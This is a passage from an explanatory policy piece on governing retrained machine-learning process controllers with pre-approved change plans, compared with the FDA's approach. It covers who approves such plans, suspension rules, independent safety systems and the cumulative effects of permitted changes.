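| Impact assessment | A hazard review with the controller stuck at each of its limits, including the effect on shared equipment and on the safety instrumented system |
| Suspension | Any demand on the safety instrumented system, six handovers to the fallback in a month, or two failed versions in a row |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the plant changes in a way that affects the controller |

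The March retraining in the earlier example used only cold-water records, so the data requirement would have stopped it. Engineers would have had to add records from the previous spring and summer before the new version could qualify.

Each version needs 600 simulated runs, which would take only ten hours on one computer at a minute a run. Engineers choose these disturbances because they are dangerous, so 600 passes do not establish a failure rate for ordinary operation. The suspension rule helps with that by counting handovers to the fallback during ordinary operation. If control normally passes to the fallback twice a month, chance alone would produce six or more handovers in only about one month in 60, so six is a good reason to stop updating and investigate.

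The plan could also save a lot of work. In the earlier example, the five models that moved valves needed 260 expert reviews a year. If each model had a yearly plan and one update in ten fell outside it, the experts would review 5 plans and 26 updates. Each plan would take far longer to review than a single update, and an engineer would still spend a few minutes confirming each of the other 234 updates.

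### Who approves the plan

The FDA is separate from the device maker and can refuse a plan. It can also count a maker's record of poor quality controls against authorisation. Under OSHA's rule, the employer would approve its own plan. A production manager who wanted fewer delays could agree to a generous margin and widen it later if too many versions failed.

A plant could partly make up for this by requiring approval from someone who does not report to the production manager, such as a process safety engineer at head office. Any loosening of the plan should go through management of change as a separate proposal. An insurer or outside specialist could review the plans for the most dangerous equipment. None of these people has the FDA's power to take a product off the market, so this arrangement would still be weaker.

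If a supplier retrains the model, the supplier should draft the parts of the plan that cover data and training, and the operator should set the limits, the disturbances and the conditions for suspension. The operator must also be able to refuse a version even if it meets the plan.

### Whether limits can contain the harm

Fibresolve assesses one patient at a time, and a doctor considers its answer alongside other evidence. A bad update could still harm many people, because the same error would recur across hospitals. But the harm would build up patient by patient, so the maker would have some chance to notice and withdraw the update, whereas one bad decision by a reactor controller could injure everyone nearby.

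Each of Fibresolve's answers is also right or wrong, so a test on 300 patients gives 300 results. A controller's decisions depend on one another, and dangerous situations are rare, so tests like Fibresolve's could not show that a controller was safe enough to run without other protection.

A plant should therefore use a change plan only where a safeguard that the updates cannot alter already protects against the worst outcome. The reactor's safety instrumented system does this, so a bad version should normally cause a shutdown rather than an accident, though the system can fail. If the controller could overfill a vessel that had no independent level trip, the plant should fit one before installing new versions without individual review, whatever simulated tests those versions had passed.

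FDA's worked examples of change plans include software for ventilator settings, which is closer to physical control than Fibresolve is. A plan for such a device would be a closer precedent for plants than one for a diagnostic program, especially if the device's maker published the results of several updates.

### When permitted changes add up

The FDA asks makers to assess the combined effect of their planned changes. This is practical only for a short list, because four optional changes can produce 16 combinations and ten can produce 1,024. Repeated retraining is harder to assess this way, because nobody knows in advance what the 52 versions will be like.

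Permitted losses can also build up from one version to the next. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their comparison as being with the originally authorised version in one place and with the prior version in another. These are the same for version 2 but would differ for version 3, where comparing with the prior version could allow the 10-point margin to apply twice. The requirement for a sensitivity above 30 per cent would still limit the total loss. US law adds a further safeguard when a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one that has a plan. The comparison must use the version that FDA reviewed, so a series of updates that FDA did not review cannot lower the standard for the new device.

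In a plant, several models may also share equipment. Suppose five identical reactors draw cooling water from a main that can supply 40 kilograms a second. In July each reactor needs 7.9, or 39.5 in total. If each controller's plan allows it to take up to 9, all five could pass their own tests while their combined demand reached 45. The reactors would run short of water on the hottest days, although no controller had exceeded its limit. Someone has to be responsible for the total drawn from the main and divide it among the five plans.

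Ordinary changes to the plant can also undermine a plan. If maintenance staff replace the cooling-water pump with a smaller one, they may fill in the change form correctly without knowing that five plans depend on a supply of 40 kilograms a second. The form should therefore include a question about whether the job affects any assumption in a model's change plan, and the pipeline should stop installing new versions until someone has answered it.
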